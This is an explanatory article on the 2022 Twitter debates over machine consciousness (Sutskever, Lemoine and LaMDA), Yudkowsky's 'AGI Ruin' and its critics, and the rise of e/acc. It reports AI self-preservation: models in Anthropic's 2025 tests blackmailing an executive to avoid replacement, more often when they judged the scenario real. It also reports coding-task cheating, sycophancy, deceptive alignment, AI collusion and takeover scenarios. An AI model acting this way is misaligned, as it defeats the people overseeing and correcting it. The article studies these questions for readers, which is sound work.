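# The AI risk debate on Twitter in 2022

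## Who was arguing, and the dispute over conscious machines

The AI risk debate on Twitter in 2022 was a series of public arguments over whether neural networks might already be conscious, whether more advanced AI would kill everyone, and whether companies should build it faster. AI researchers used Twitter (X since 2023) to announce and critique papers, and reporters went there to learn what researchers thought. Anybody could reply to anybody, so a chief scientist, a linguistics professor, a start-up founder and a pseudonymous user could argue in the same thread. Posts were limited to 280 characters, which left little room for defining terms.

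Most of the arguments concerned language models. A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. Engineers train it to predict text, and it can then write and converse. Developers often follow this with human feedback training, in which people rate the model's answers and the developers adjust the model towards the answers that raters prefer, as OpenAI did for ChatGPT. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds people at most mental work. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its makers or users intend.

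People who worried about AI belonged to different camps. AI safety researchers tried to prevent serious accidents with AI, which in this debate mainly meant the loss of human control or human extinction. AI ethics researchers studied the harms of systems already in use, such as bias, misinformation and the use of people's work without consent. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide which donations and careers do the most good. It was one of the main funders of AI safety, so critics often treated the two as one, though much of EA's money went to global health.

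| Date in 2022 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 February | Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI tweets that large neural networks may be "slightly conscious" |
| 6 April | OpenAI announces the image generator DALL-E 2 |
| 31 May | First posts of effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement for faster AI development |
| 5 June | Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety writer, publishes "AGI Ruin", which argues that AGI would kill everyone |
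| 11 June | The Washington Post reports a Google engineer's belief that the chatbot LaMDA is sentient |
| 22 July | Google announces the engineer's dismissal |
| 11 November | The crypto exchange FTX, whose founder funded AI safety, files for bankruptcy |
| 30 November | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |

The e/acc posts, "AGI Ruin" and the LaMDA story thus all appeared within two weeks. Consciousness was the subject that reached the newspapers first.

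### "Slightly conscious"

Sutskever was a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist. His full tweet, which Futurism dated to 9 February, was "it may be that today's large neural networks are slightly conscious", and he gave no argument with it.

Taken literally, this is a very weak claim. "It may be" expresses only a possibility, so someone who saw a one-in-a-hundred chance of faint experience could agree with it. He didn't name a system when he wrote "today's large neural networks"; Pressenza guessed that he meant GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020. "Slightly" implies that consciousness comes in degrees, and it is hard to say what the word would mean if a thing either has experience or has none. Most of the trouble arose because he didn't define "conscious". Philosophers usually mean subjective experience, in the sense that there is something it is like to be a cat but not a rock.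 Other people use the word for attention, self-monitoring or understanding, and the tweet makes a different claim under each definition.

The people who replied used different criteria for consciousness. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, answered "Nope", and added that consciousness would need a particular large-scale architecture that no current network had. Judea Pearl, who won the Turing Award for work on reasoning under uncertainty, said that "deep understanding" of some domain had to come first. Analytics India Magazine's *Is AI conscious already?* collected both replies. Pearl measured understanding by a hierarchy of three kinds of question: what goes with what, what would happen if somebody acted, and what would have happened had they acted otherwise. He wrote that large networks had yet to answer questions at all three levels.

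LeCun's objection is about how a system works inside, though he does not say in the tweet which architecture is missing, while Pearl's is about what a system can do. Pearl's objection fits intelligence better than experience. Few people conclude that a mouse feels nothing because it does not answer questions about what might have been.

Two other respondents objected to the word "consciousness" itself. The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene pointed Sutskever to a 2017 paper Dehaene had co-written, which argued that the word conflates two different kinds of information processing in the brain. Jacy Reese Anthis of the Sentience Institute, a research group on the moral status of non-human minds, went further, denying that there was any fact of the matter. Anthis compared the word to "star" as it was used before astronomers could tell stars from planets, and proposed measuring narrower things,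 such as perception or positive and negative emotion.

Few replies supported the claim. Andrej Karpathy, then head of AI at Tesla, replied "agree", according to *The Black Box Awakens* (2022). Much of the rest was mockery. The technology critic Jürgen Geuter suggested the claim was a "sales pitch" for a start-up running simple statistics. Leon Derczynski, a computer scientist in Copenhagen, thought a teapot orbiting the Sun was more plausible, since "we have good definitions of teapots". Al-Sibai's *Researchers Furious Over Claim That AI Is Already Conscious* quotes these replies along with one from the AI researcher Toby Walsh. His complaint was practical. He said it takes months of effort after each such remark to bring people back to the realistic opportunities and threats.

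Tamay Besiroglu, a computer scientist at MIT, mainly defended asking whether AI models might be conscious. He was not sure that any were, and doubted that anyone could draw a clear line between "not conscious" and "maybe slightly conscious". He was disappointed that people ridiculed the question, and thought a field that laughed at it would cope badly with the strange and important questions of the coming decades.

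### Blake Lemoine and LaMDA

Four months later the question of machine consciousness came up again, this time about LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications), Google's unreleased system for building chatbots. Tiku (2022) reported the story in the Washington Post article *The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life*. Blake Lemoine had been at Google for about seven years and worked in its Responsible AI group. In the autumn of 2021 he signed up to test LaMDA for discriminatory or hateful speech. Lemoine, an ordained mystic Christian priest, talked to LaMDA about religion, noticed that its answers turned to its own rights and personhood, and pressed further.

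In April 2022 Lemoine sent Google executives a document that included a long interview with LaMDA. The interview contained LaMDA's statements that it felt joy and loneliness, meditated every day and had a deep fear of being switched off, which would be "exactly like death". Readers found the text eerie when Lemoine later put a version online.

The transcript in Lemoine (2022), *Is LaMDA Sentient?*, was spliced together from several conversations, as a note at the end explains. Lemoine held four with LaMDA on 28 March, and a collaborator held five on 30 March. The two cut these down to a readable length, moved some exchanges around and reworded some of their own prompts, which they marked. They kept LaMDA's answers verbatim, except that they joined some continuations into single replies. Lemoine disclosed all of this and linked the raw logs, so there was no deception. Still, some of the flow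 that impressed readers came from the two editing the text to make it enjoyable to read. They also asked leading questions. Near the start, Lemoine told LaMDA he assumed it would like more people at Google to know it was sentient, and asked whether that was true.

Two Google managers, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Jen Gennai, looked into the claim and rejected it, though Agüera y Arcas wrote in the Economist that June that neural networks were making strides towards consciousness. Lemoine then spoke to a representative of the House Judiciary Committee about what he considered unethical conduct at Google, and brought in a lawyer for LaMDA. He later said that LaMDA had asked for an attorney and he had only made the introduction (Lodewick, 2022, *Google's suspended AI engineer corrects the record*).

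On Monday 6 June Google put Lemoine on paid leave for breaking its confidentiality policy. Before losing access he wrote to an internal mailing list of 200 people under the subject line "LaMDA is sentient", and nobody answered. The Post's story and Lemoine's online transcript followed on Saturday 11 June. NPR's *The Google engineer who sees company's AI as 'sentient'* (2022) and Bloomberg's *Google Debate Over 'Sentient' Bots Overshadows Deeper AI Issues* (2022) reversed this order and said Google suspended him after he went public. Lemoine had posted about his leave on the day it began, five days before the story ran.

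Google replied that ethicists and technologists had reviewed the concerns and found no evidence that LaMDA was sentient, and "lots of evidence against it". It added that hundreds of its researchers and engineers had talked to the system, and that it knew of nobody else who had drawn Lemoine's conclusion. On 22 July it announced that it had dismissed him. CNN (2022) reported that he was dismissed for persistently violating employment and data security policies. Google also called his claims "wholly unfounded", but it did not give his belief as the reason for the dismissal.

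### Would a language model say this either way?

Lemoine gave different accounts of why he believed in LaMDA. To the Post he said he had reached the conclusion as a priest and had afterwards tried to prove it by experiment. In the April document he was more careful and asked only that colleagues take the question seriously. But there is an argument running through his statements, and it goes roughly like this:

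1. LaMDA says that it has feelings, wants and an awareness of itself.
2. It talks about these things consistently. By Lemoine's account, which Cabral (2022), in *Google fires software engineer Blake Lemoine*, quoted, it had been "incredibly consistent" for six months about what it wanted and what rights it had.
3. Something that talks about itself in this way is probably a person. "I know a person when I talk to it," he told the Post, whether it has a brain or a billion lines of code.
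4. So LaMDA is probably a person.

Nobody disputed that LaMDA produced the sentences, but Google and nearly every researcher who commented objected, in some form, that a model trained on human writing would produce them whether or not it felt anything. People write constantly about fear, loneliness and death, and they have written plenty of fiction in which a machine describes its own.

Odds make the point more exact. A report of feelings should change one's odds that LaMDA is conscious by this factor:

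P(report | conscious) ÷ P(report | not conscious)

If training on human text makes the report about equally likely whether or not the model is conscious, the factor is close to one, and the transcript should barely change readers' beliefs. Listeners have other reasons to believe a human stranger's report, because the stranger has the same kind of brain and body as they do and flinches at the same things.

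Three pieces of evidence suggest that the factor was near one for LaMDA. The best comes from Tiku, who tried the system in early June and asked whether it ever thought of itself as a person. It said no and described itself as an "AI-powered dialog agent". Lemoine explained that Tiku had never treated LaMDA like a person, so it had assumed that Tiku wanted a robot. His explanation undermines most of his case, because if LaMDA's answers follow what the user seems to expect, Lemoine's expectations shaped its "yes" as much as Tiku's shaped its "no". Google's own example, in Ars Technica (2022), was that such a model will describe what it is like to be an ice cream dinosaur if asked.

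LaMDA's claims about itself were also false where they could be checked, which makes the claims that can't be checked much less credible. It mentioned enjoying time with friends and family, and Lemoine said in the interview that it often described things he knew had never happened, such as being in a classroom. It also claimed to meditate daily. Max Kreminski, who studies computational media at the University of California, Santa Cruz, told Bloomberg that if LaMDA was like other large language models, its weights were frozen after training and it had nowhere else to store new information. In that case, it could not have been "thinking" in the background between conversations.

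Lemoine himself wrote that LaMDA generates personas, and that some of their properties stay stable from one conversation to the next while others vary. A small amount of training can produce that sort of consistency. In a much later experiment, *Consciousness Cluster*, researchers trained GPT-4.1 and two other models on just 600 examples of claiming to be conscious and to have emotions. The models' answers then expressed a coherent set of preferences that the examples had not contained, including a desire for lasting memory, objections to having their thoughts monitored and the view that they deserved moral consideration.

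The objection removes a piece of evidence that LaMDA had feelings, but it doesn't show that LaMDA had none. It applies equally to a chatbot that denies having feelings. Many people on Twitter made the stronger claim that LaMDA was not sentient. Kahn (2022), in *A.I. experts say the Google researcher's claim that his chatbot became 'sentient'*, found that nearly all prominent researchers agreed, and the psychologist Gary Marcus called the idea that it was sentient "nonsense on stilts". The stronger claim needs an argument about how the system works, such as Kreminski's, and a view of what consciousness requires.

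### Stochastic parrots, and the charge of distraction

The well-known paper *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) had already argued that language is a system of signs, each pairing a form with a meaning, and that language models train only on the forms. A model therefore stitches together likely sequences of words without access to what they mean. The paper also explains why readers feel otherwise. People understand one another by automatically building a picture of the speaker's beliefs and intentions, even when they read a text by someone they have never met. They do the same with a model's fluent output, so the paper describes the coherence they find there as "in the eye of the beholder".

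The part about readers describes Lemoine's case well, and it does not depend on the part about models. The claim that models have no access to meaning is more disputed. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, a later reply, argues that the claim is refuted on some readings and still valid on others, and that the dispute persists because nobody defined the claim clearly. Understanding is also separate from feeling, and a system might have either one with little or none of the other.

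Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the paper, had led Google's Ethical AI team until the company forced them out after a dispute over it, Gebru in 2020 and Mitchell in 2021. Mitchell knew Lemoine and used to introduce him to newcomers as "Google's conscience". In *We Warned Google that people might believe AI was sentient*, published on 17 June, six days after the Post's story, Gebru and Mitchell (2022) raised an objection that applies whether or not LaMDA was conscious.

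Part of the dispute was over whether debating sentience kept people from discussing what language models already do. Gebru had complained on Twitter that everyone had "spent the whole weekend discussing sentience", adding, "Derailing mission accomplished." As an example of what deserved attention, she and Mitchell cited a study in which GPT-3 completed the phrase "Two Muslims walked into a" with something violent 66 times out of 100.

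The other part concerns responsibility, because calling a product sentient suggests that an independent being, not the company that built it, is to blame for the harm it does. Emily Bender, the linguist who co-wrote the parrots paper, gave Bloomberg an example from 2015, when Google's photo software labelled a Black software developer and his friend as gorillas. Bender said that if people had been talking about sentient software then, Google could have blamed the software.

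Gebru and Mitchell also blamed industry leaders for the mood, quoting "slightly conscious" as an example. The same argument had broken out on Twitter the weekend the story appeared. Miles Brundage, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, called Lemoine's belief "a wake-up call" about how readily people confuse creativity, intelligence and consciousness, but did not think OpenAI's own statements had contributed. Bender replied sarcastically that OpenAI claimed to be approaching AGI by building ever bigger language models, yet saw no effect on what people believed about chatbots. It is doubtful that OpenAI's statements explain Lemoine's belief, since he began his conversations months before Sutskever's tweet and gave religious reasons, but an effect on the wider public is more plausible.

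The worry about responsibility is reasonable as a concern about how the public assigns blame, but a chatbot's sentience would not logically excuse the company that made it. A dog is sentient, and its owner is still responsible if it bites someone. The worry about attention assumes that interest in one topic reduces interest in the other, and the evidence for that was one weekend on Twitter. Lemoine is an awkward example for it because he encountered LaMDA while testing it for bias, and after his dismissal he used his fame to complain about that bias. Prater (2022), in *Google's AI chatbot*, reported his claims that LaMDA had called Muslims more violent than Christians, and that Google's engineers were blind to such problems because they had never been poor or lived in communities of colour.

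Those who defended asking whether machines could be conscious, including Besiroglu, replied that uncertainty is a reason to study the question. People may mistreat future systems in enormous numbers if they wrongly deny that those systems have experiences, or give rights and sympathy to a company's product if they wrongly believe it has them. In late November the philosopher David Chalmers spoke about the subject at NeurIPS, one of the largest AI research conferences, and put the chance that the language models of the day were conscious at less than about one in ten. Mitchell, on the other side of the dispute, expected the problem to grow. "If one person perceives consciousness today, then more will tomorrow," she wrote on Twitter, and she did not expect agreement any time soon.

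### Sutskever's test, and research since

In the spring of 2023 Sutskever described an experiment that would address the problem with LaMDA's testimony (transcript in Stanford eCorner's *A Test for AI Consciousness*, 2023). Trainers would raise an AI on carefully chosen data about balls, castles and toys, perhaps with years of lessons from many teachers. They would never mention consciousness and would talk about experience only at the most superficial level. Then somebody would describe consciousness to the AI. If it answered that it had been feeling the same thing all along but had lacked the words, that would be "definitely something to think about". He said that nobody could run this experiment yet, because it needs an AI that learns quickly from little data. In the same conversation he explained the thinking behind a word like "slightly", saying that consciousness is a matter of degree,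 lower in someone exhausted and drunk, and tapering off from large primates through dogs and cats to mice and insects.

In terms of the odds above, the idea is to make the report unlikely from a system that feels nothing. The philosopher Susan Schneider and the astrophysicist Edwin Turner had earlier proposed a similar test, in which researchers keep an AI from seeing human writing about consciousness. *Artificial Consciousness as Interface Representation* (2025) raises the main difficulty with this approach. It may be impossible to teach an AI enough vocabulary for the conversation without also teaching it the ideas it isn't supposed to learn. Sutskever's imagined AI already knows how to use the word "feeling". Failing the test would also prove little, since a dog would fail it too, though dogs presumably have feelings.

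Experiments on ordinary models have produced conflicting results. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) found that models claimed to have experiences when prompts directed their attention to their own processing, but almost never when prompts only raised the topic of consciousness. Such claims appeared in 96 percent of responses when the researchers suppressed internal features linked to deception, and in 16 percent when they amplified those features. *The State of AI Consciousness Research* notes that suppressing deception may simply reveal a tendency to claim consciousness that the model learned from human text, the same objection raised against Lemoine. *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience* (2026) found that open models consistently deny being sentient, and that classifiers built to detect a model's underlying beliefs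 gave no clear sign that the denials were untruthful.

Other researchers set self-reports aside and compare a system's design with the requirements for consciousness in neuroscientific theories. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that the best-known assessment, from 2023, found no strong candidate among the systems of the time and no obvious technical barrier to building one. Dehaene, who had answered Sutskever's tweet with a paper, has since examined findings from inside a model made by the AI company Anthropic. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) concluded that the model approximates the functional architecture of conscious processing, but lacks a body and lasting episodic memory and has a different sense of self. Such comparisons assume that the right computation is enough for consciousness. Biological naturalists, who tie consciousness to living organisms, reject that assumption.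 *AI and Consciousness* (2026) points out that no current AI system qualifies as conscious on their view.

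## Yudkowsky's case that AGI would kill everyone, and the replies

Six days before the LaMDA story, Eliezer Yudkowsky published an argument that an AI good enough at planning would kill everyone unless its makers first solved the alignment problem, which he said they were not on course to do. The argument doesn't depend on whether the AI has feelings, because an AI without them could still be good at planning.

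Yudkowsky is a writer and AI researcher who founded LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI. In 2000 he co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), originally to speed up the creation of smarter-than-human AI. He came to think that such an AI would be lethal by default, and MIRI switched to working on alignment. In December 2020 his colleague Nate Soares wrote that the research push MIRI had begun in 2017 had "largely failed".

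On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky posted "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy" on LessWrong. He wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment, or even try very hard, and that people should aim to help it die with slightly more dignity. He measured dignity by the log odds of survival, log₂(p ÷ (1 − p)), where p is the chance that humanity survives. A project that raises the chance from 0.01 percent to 0.02 percent adds about one unit, although both figures round to zero, so small improvements are still worth making on this measure. He also warned readers against desperate or unethical schemes, which he thought would fail anyway. He ended the post by half-pretending it was an April Fool's joke, but a colleague later explained, with his approval, that only the title and that ending were jokes.

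Yudkowsky (2022) gave his reasons two months later, on 5 June, in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*. He introduced its 43 numbered points as a poorly organised list of rants. There is little record of the Twitter reaction, and the long replies appeared on forums and blogs. The recommendations site upcarta preserves two tweets from 8 June. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, found "plenty I disagree with here" but called the post "important and well worth reading". Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, recommended "more eyes on this problem". Neither said in his tweet which points he accepted or rejected.

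Another Twitter exchange that June concerned the burden of proof. One user accused companies of recklessness for building AGI while knowing the risks. Michael Page replied that nobody had laid out the case for those risks very clearly, and that people who say a technology will kill everyone should have to meet a high standard. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, doubted that clearer arguments would help much, because people find it hard to accept that their own job does harm.

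### What Yudkowsky claimed, and what Christiano granted

Yudkowsky set a very low bar for success in *AGI Ruin*. He counted alignment as solved "if there are any survivors", and would have accepted an AGI that did something hugely useful with a less than 50% chance of killing over a billion people. He claimed that the methods of 2022 could not achieve even this.

Yudkowsky did not think aligning a superintelligence was impossible in principle. He thought people could probably build an aligned one in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, full of simple methods that work. He compared such methods to a change in the formula that determines what each unit of a neural network passes on. For decades most researchers used a complicated formula that worked badly in networks with many layers, before the field adopted an extremely simple one, max(x, 0), which returns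 x if x is positive and zero otherwise.

He also assumed that readers accepted two older ideas. "Orthogonality" is the claim that a system can combine almost any level of intelligence with almost any goal. "Instrumental convergence" is the claim that most goals give a system the same intermediate aims, such as gaining resources and stopping people from switching it off. If both are true, an AI could kill people without hating them, because they were in the way of some other goal.

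As an example, Yudkowsky imagined an AI that emails DNA sequences to a company that makes proteins, then persuades somebody to mix the results in a beaker. The mixture builds microscopic machines, which spread through the air and kill everyone at the same moment. He meant this as a minimum, because he assumed a real superintelligence would think of something better.

Paul Christiano, who helped develop human feedback training and once led alignment work at OpenAI, replied on 19 June with *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022), which began with 19 points of agreement. He agreed that powerful AI systems had a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly taking control from humanity, that they might arrive soon and without a clear warning, and that the world might respond badly even if everybody saw the danger. He also agreed that many alignment projects avoided the main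 difficulties. But he found the nanotechnology story implausible, because he expected that well before any AI could carry it out, weaker AIs would have either overpowered people in more mundane ways or transformed human research.

Christiano stated most of his disagreements with Yudkowsky without arguing for them. *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* (2023), by a writer closer to Yudkowsky's side, rejected many of Christiano's points but agreed that they covered most of the important disputes.

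In August, eight members of the alignment team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, rated the list point by point in *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022). They largely agreed that an unaligned superintelligence could take over. But they often marked agreement with a point as worded while rejecting what Yudkowsky concluded from it.

### The first critical try

According to Yudkowsky, most of the danger comes from point 3. At some stage, developers will run an AI that can kill everyone. He called this the "first critical try", and if the AI's alignment fails then, nobody will be left to correct the mistake.

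As an invented example, suppose that any attempt to align a dangerous AI has a 10 percent chance of working. If people could survive their failures and make 50 independent attempts, as they roughly can in most sciences, the chance of at least one success would rise to 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or 99.5 percent.

Christiano agreed that alignment has to work on the first critical try, but he accused Yudkowsky of conflating this with the claim that nobody can learn anything about alignment before then, which Christiano rejected. With the invented numbers, experiments on weaker systems might raise the 10 percent to 60 or 90 before the critical try. Yudkowsky had written that people could gather "all sorts of information" from weaker systems, so the two disagree about how much of that information would still hold for a stronger one.

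Other critics deny that there is a sharp threshold. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) wrote *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* in reply to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book that Yudkowsky and Soares published that year. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, so they have an obvious interest in the answer. (Besiroglu had also defended asking about conscious machines in February 2022.) They pointed out that there is a wide range between helplessness and the power to destroy humanity. Microsoft, for instance, is hard to shut down but can't take over the world. If AIs pass through that middle range, people can find faults and fix them, as they did with cars and planes.

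Yudkowsky and Soares had replied in advance with a comparison to dragons. If people enslave young dragons, it hardly matters how slowly the dragons grow, because the adults will still roast their captors. Barnett and colleagues answered that nobody knows anything about raising dragons. Gradual gains in ability give developers more chances to learn, but they do not guarantee that developers will notice the important faults or that a correction will keep working as the system grows stronger.

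### Competitors and the "pivotal act"

Yudkowsky thought that a company that avoided the critical try by never building a dangerous system would only leave the problem to somebody else. GPUs, the chips that developers use to train and run AI, are everywhere, and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. He guessed that two years after the leading developer became able to destroy the world, five others would be able to. He thought an agreement among the large companies would delay this, but only a complete worldwide halt in hardware and software progress would prevent it. He singled out Facebook AI Research, Meta's laboratory, as a place whose leaders openly scorned talk of AGI safety.

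Yudkowsky also argued that building only weak, safe AI would not help. A sponge is perfectly safe, he wrote, but it won't stop another laboratory from destroying the world six months later. He concluded that whoever first had an AGI would need to use it for a "pivotal act", a very large action that prevents anyone else from building an unaligned AGI. His usual example was burning all the GPUs in the world, which he said he did not advocate and used only to show roughly how powerful the AI would have to be. An AI that powerful could also kill everyone, so in his view developers would still have to solve the alignment problem.

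This was among the points the DeepMind team disagreed with most. They accepted that something has to end the period of danger, but not that a few people would do it in one sudden move. One of them expected most of the world to oppose building such an ambitious AGI, and wanted to use AI to explain the risks and improve regulation. Christiano also called the idea misguided. He thought aligned AIs could lower the risk through many smaller steps, such as speeding up alignment research, demonstrating the danger convincingly and using up the opportunities a hostile AI would need to grow.

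These replies rely on governments and companies cooperating more than Yudkowsky expected. The DeepMind team was divided over this. Several members thought worldwide cooperation would be very hard, though one suggested that an agreement among Western laboratories might be enough.

Pivotal acts were also awkward to explain to outsiders. After a LessWrong user posted *Summary of "AGI Ruin"*, a reader asked the author to cut the section on them, calling it "wildly inappropriate" for a technology executive or a senior military officer. The author kept the section but removed the mention of burning GPUs.

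### From weak systems to strong ones

Developers train a model by letting it act, scoring the result and adjusting the model. They can't do this with actions that would kill the people doing the scoring. Yudkowsky argued in points 10 to 15 that they will therefore have to train the system while it is weak and hope that what it learned still holds once it is strong.

He gave several reasons to doubt this. Some faults appear only in capable systems, and his main example was an AI that deliberately looks more aligned than it is. Lacking better information, he guessed that around half of the serious problems would appear only after this one. An AI also cannot seriously consider overthrowing its makers until it could succeed. Developers could stage a harmless imitation of that choice and train the AI to refuse, but he expected this to be a patch that would break when the AI began to think in new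 ways. And if abilities rise quickly, many safeguards might fail at once.

Members of the DeepMind team thought that researchers could deliberately produce early examples of these faults and study them. One also asked why training should stop before the dangerous stage. The team disagreed among themselves about sudden jumps in ability.

Christiano expected AI to improve itself much as people improve it, by doing research, and to get better at this gradually rather than in a sudden jump. He thought that by the time AI could double the speed of AI research, it should also be able to speed up alignment research a great deal. He conceded that this does not solve the problem, but argued that safety work need not fall behind simply because AI is accelerating everything.

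Yudkowsky doubted that people could trust such help. A superhuman AI's plan is worth getting because it contains something people could not have worked out, and he inferred that they could not check all its effects either. A second AI might check the plan, but he thought two sufficiently intelligent systems could make a deal that harmed humanity. Christiano replied that in almost every field, checking work is much easier than producing it. This is true of a mathematical proof or a program with good tests, but less clearly true of a claim that some training method will make a far more intelligent AI safe, because the only decisive test might be the critical try itself.

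### Evolution and the goals that training produces

Yudkowsky argued that even if developers could write down exactly what they want and train an AI on it, the AI might still end up wanting something else. He cited human evolution as evidence. Natural selection "trained" humans on a single score, roughly how many copies of their genes they left. Yet few people care about that score; they care about things that used to go along with it, such as food and sex, and once they were clever enough to invent contraception, they used it.

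In points 21 and 22, Yudkowsky explained why he expected an AI's abilities to carry over to new conditions better than its goals. False beliefs get corrected when predictions based on them fail, which pushes all capable systems towards a similar picture of the world. Nothing similar corrects a goal that fits every training example but differs from the intended goal elsewhere. Humans, for example, kept enough general intelligence to reach the Moon even as they drifted away from what evolution had selected them for.

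Christiano thought animal breeding was a better comparison than natural selection, because developers can watch what they are producing and shape it on purpose. He thought it quite likely that if humans had been bred for friendliness and willingness to accept correction, they would have those traits today. He acknowledged that the process might break down at abilities far above human ones.

Barnett and colleagues objected to the mechanism. Natural selection can act only on the genome, which contains far less information than a brain and nothing that a person learns in life. Training adjusts every number in a neural network directly, so they compared it to learning within a lifetime. For example, a child who grows up where everyone condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too.

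Yudkowsky had anticipated this objection in *AGI Ruin*. He answered that evolution is still the only process known to have produced a general intelligence, and that humans broke away from evolution's "goal" only after they had become generally intelligent, late in their development and in one fast burst. One case shows that this can happen, but it is weak evidence that it nearly always will, particularly if AI training differs from evolution in the ways his critics describe.

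Point 20 is that the score itself can also be wrong, because the raters in human feedback training make predictable mistakes. A model that learns their preferences perfectly also learns their mistakes, and a sufficiently capable one could earn high ratings by deceiving them. One DeepMind respondent hoped to keep the rating process more intelligent than the model it rates.

People could survive all these faults if the AI let them correct it, a property researchers call corrigibility. In point 23, Yudkowsky argued that goal-directed reasoning works against corrigibility. A robot with the goal of bringing coffee has a reason to avoid destruction, because "you can't bring the coffee if you're dead". MIRI had tried and failed to define an agent that would accept being shut down without trying to cause the shutdown. Yudkowsky compared training for corrigibility to teaching a system arithmetic with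 one exception, that 222 + 222 = 555. The DeepMind team mostly agreed that making an AI corrigible would be difficult, but several members hoped to avoid building systems that pursue outcomes so single-mindedly.

### Looking inside the system

If researchers could read an AI's plans, they would not have to judge it by its behaviour. Yudkowsky wrote that nobody knew what was going on inside the "giant inscrutable matrices" of numbers. DeepMind respondents broadly agreed that this was true in 2022, though some expected the field to improve.

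He also argued that better tools would not be enough. If developers train an AI against a detector of bad thoughts, they partly reward good thoughts and partly reward bad ones that the detector misses. Developers who discovered that a system planned to kill people would not learn from this how to build one that didn't. If they stopped, a competitor would carry on.

One of the DeepMind respondents thought this badly underrated the discovery's effect. They expected proof that an existing prototype was trying to kill people to "massively" change the discussion in laboratories and governments, and so make cooperation easier. This reply depends on the argument about competitors, because a warning helps only if enough of the people who hear it are willing to stop.

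### What later models showed

By 2025 there were much more capable systems to examine. In an online appendix to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares listed behaviour they thought fitted their theory, including blackmail by Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 and regular cheating on coding tasks by the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Barnett and colleagues replied that blackmail and cheating are human habits, and so are bad evidence for the book's claim that AIs have alien motives. They also called such behaviour rare, and asked why millions of daily conversations had not exposed AIs plotting to kill everyone.

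The human origin of a motive is not very reassuring, because one person with superhuman intelligence and ordinary selfishness would also be dangerous, as a reader of their essay remarked. It is harder to judge what a chatbot's everyday good behaviour shows, and LaMDA's reports of its feelings raised a similar problem. Yudkowsky and Soares argued that developers train chatbots until they sound friendly, so a friendly answer is weak evidence that the system is safe. Barnett and colleagues compared this argument to suspecting a co-worker who brings in home-made biscuits of trying to poison the office. But people have a lot of other evidence about their co-workers, and they know much less about what training leaves inside a neural network.

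The blackmail result comes from fictional scenarios that Anthropic wrote for tests in 2025. Models from several developers, each acting as a company's email agent, learned that an executive planned to replace them and was having an affair, and they threatened to reveal the affair. This supports Yudkowsky's expectation that an AI with a task will resist being switched off, although Anthropic designed the scenario to leave the models few other options.

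Anthropic also looked at whether Claude Opus 4 believed the scenario was real. The model used blackmail in 55 percent of cases when it wrote that the scenario was real, and in 6.5 percent when it wrote that it was in a test. This supports Yudkowsky's warning in point 31 that people can't rely on watching an AI's behaviour if the AI has reason to mislead them. It also supports Christiano, because researchers found the problem, and could begin to study it, in a model far too weak to overpower anyone.

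The appendix also includes an update that made ChatGPT extremely flattering. This is a mild case of the fault in point 20, since users tend to rate flattery highly. OpenAI withdrew the update within days, and Barnett and colleagues expect this ordinary cycle of noticing and repairing faults to continue. OpenAI could repair this fault because users could see it and the model could not prevent the change.

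## The case for speeding AI up

A few pseudonymous Twitter users announced effective accelerationism, or e/acc (pronounced "ee-ack"), five days before Yudkowsky published "AGI Ruin". Its supporters want people to develop AI and other technology faster, with little central control, which is nearly the opposite of Yudkowsky's aim. Before the announcement, the founders had been mocking AI safety among themselves.

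### How e/acc began

The founders got to know each other in Twitter Spaces, live audio rooms on the site. The best known of them posted as BasedBeff and later as Beff Jezos, a play on Jeff Bezos. In December 2023 Forbes identified him as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked at X, Google's secretive research laboratory. Verdon said in AlphaGrowth's *e/acc explained by @BasedBeffJezos* (2024) that he felt isolated at the laboratory and was joining conversations at 3 a.m. in 2021. In a Space held in early 2023, transcribed in diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), his co-founder bayeslord recalled audiences of five or ten, perhaps 20. Verdon said in the same conversation that he knew talented people who had become depressed about the future from reading too much LessWrong, and that he wanted to spread something more positive.

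Know Your Meme's *e/acc (Effective Accelerationism)* traces the earliest known posts to 31 May and 1 June 2022, when BasedBeff, creatine_cycle and zestular, who also wrote as "swarthy", took credit for "inventing a new philosophy with the boys". Later accounts usually count bayeslord as a fourth founder. Swarthy defined the term in a Substack newsletter on 31 May, and said it differed from both effective altruism and right-wing accelerationism.

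Sources disagree about who wrote that first text. Verdon said in 2024 that it had appeared on "my original substack", which he could no longer get into, and other accounts credit all four founders. But the movement's second text, which Verdon and bayeslord published only six weeks after the first, credits "the original post by Swarthy", and it is better evidence than a recollection two years later. Verdon thought zestular came up with the name, which they meant as a way to troll effective altruists.

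The other half of the name comes from accelerationism, a set of ideas associated with the British philosopher Nick Land. Land described capitalism as a force that remakes society and that people do not really control. Left-wing, right-wing and "unconditional" accelerationists had all argued on Twitter before e/acc existed. Verdon and bayeslord credited Land in a footnote with the idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence, but they were much more cheerful about where it was heading. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen told them in 2023 that most accelerationists wanted to speed things up to break them, whereas he wanted more economic growth. Some earlier accelerationists found e/acc tame. Xenogothic's *Effective Accelerationism* (2023) called it "a centrist accelerationism", and Xenogothic was amused when Garry Tan, head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, defended e/acc by describing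 himself as a moderate Democrat and centrist.

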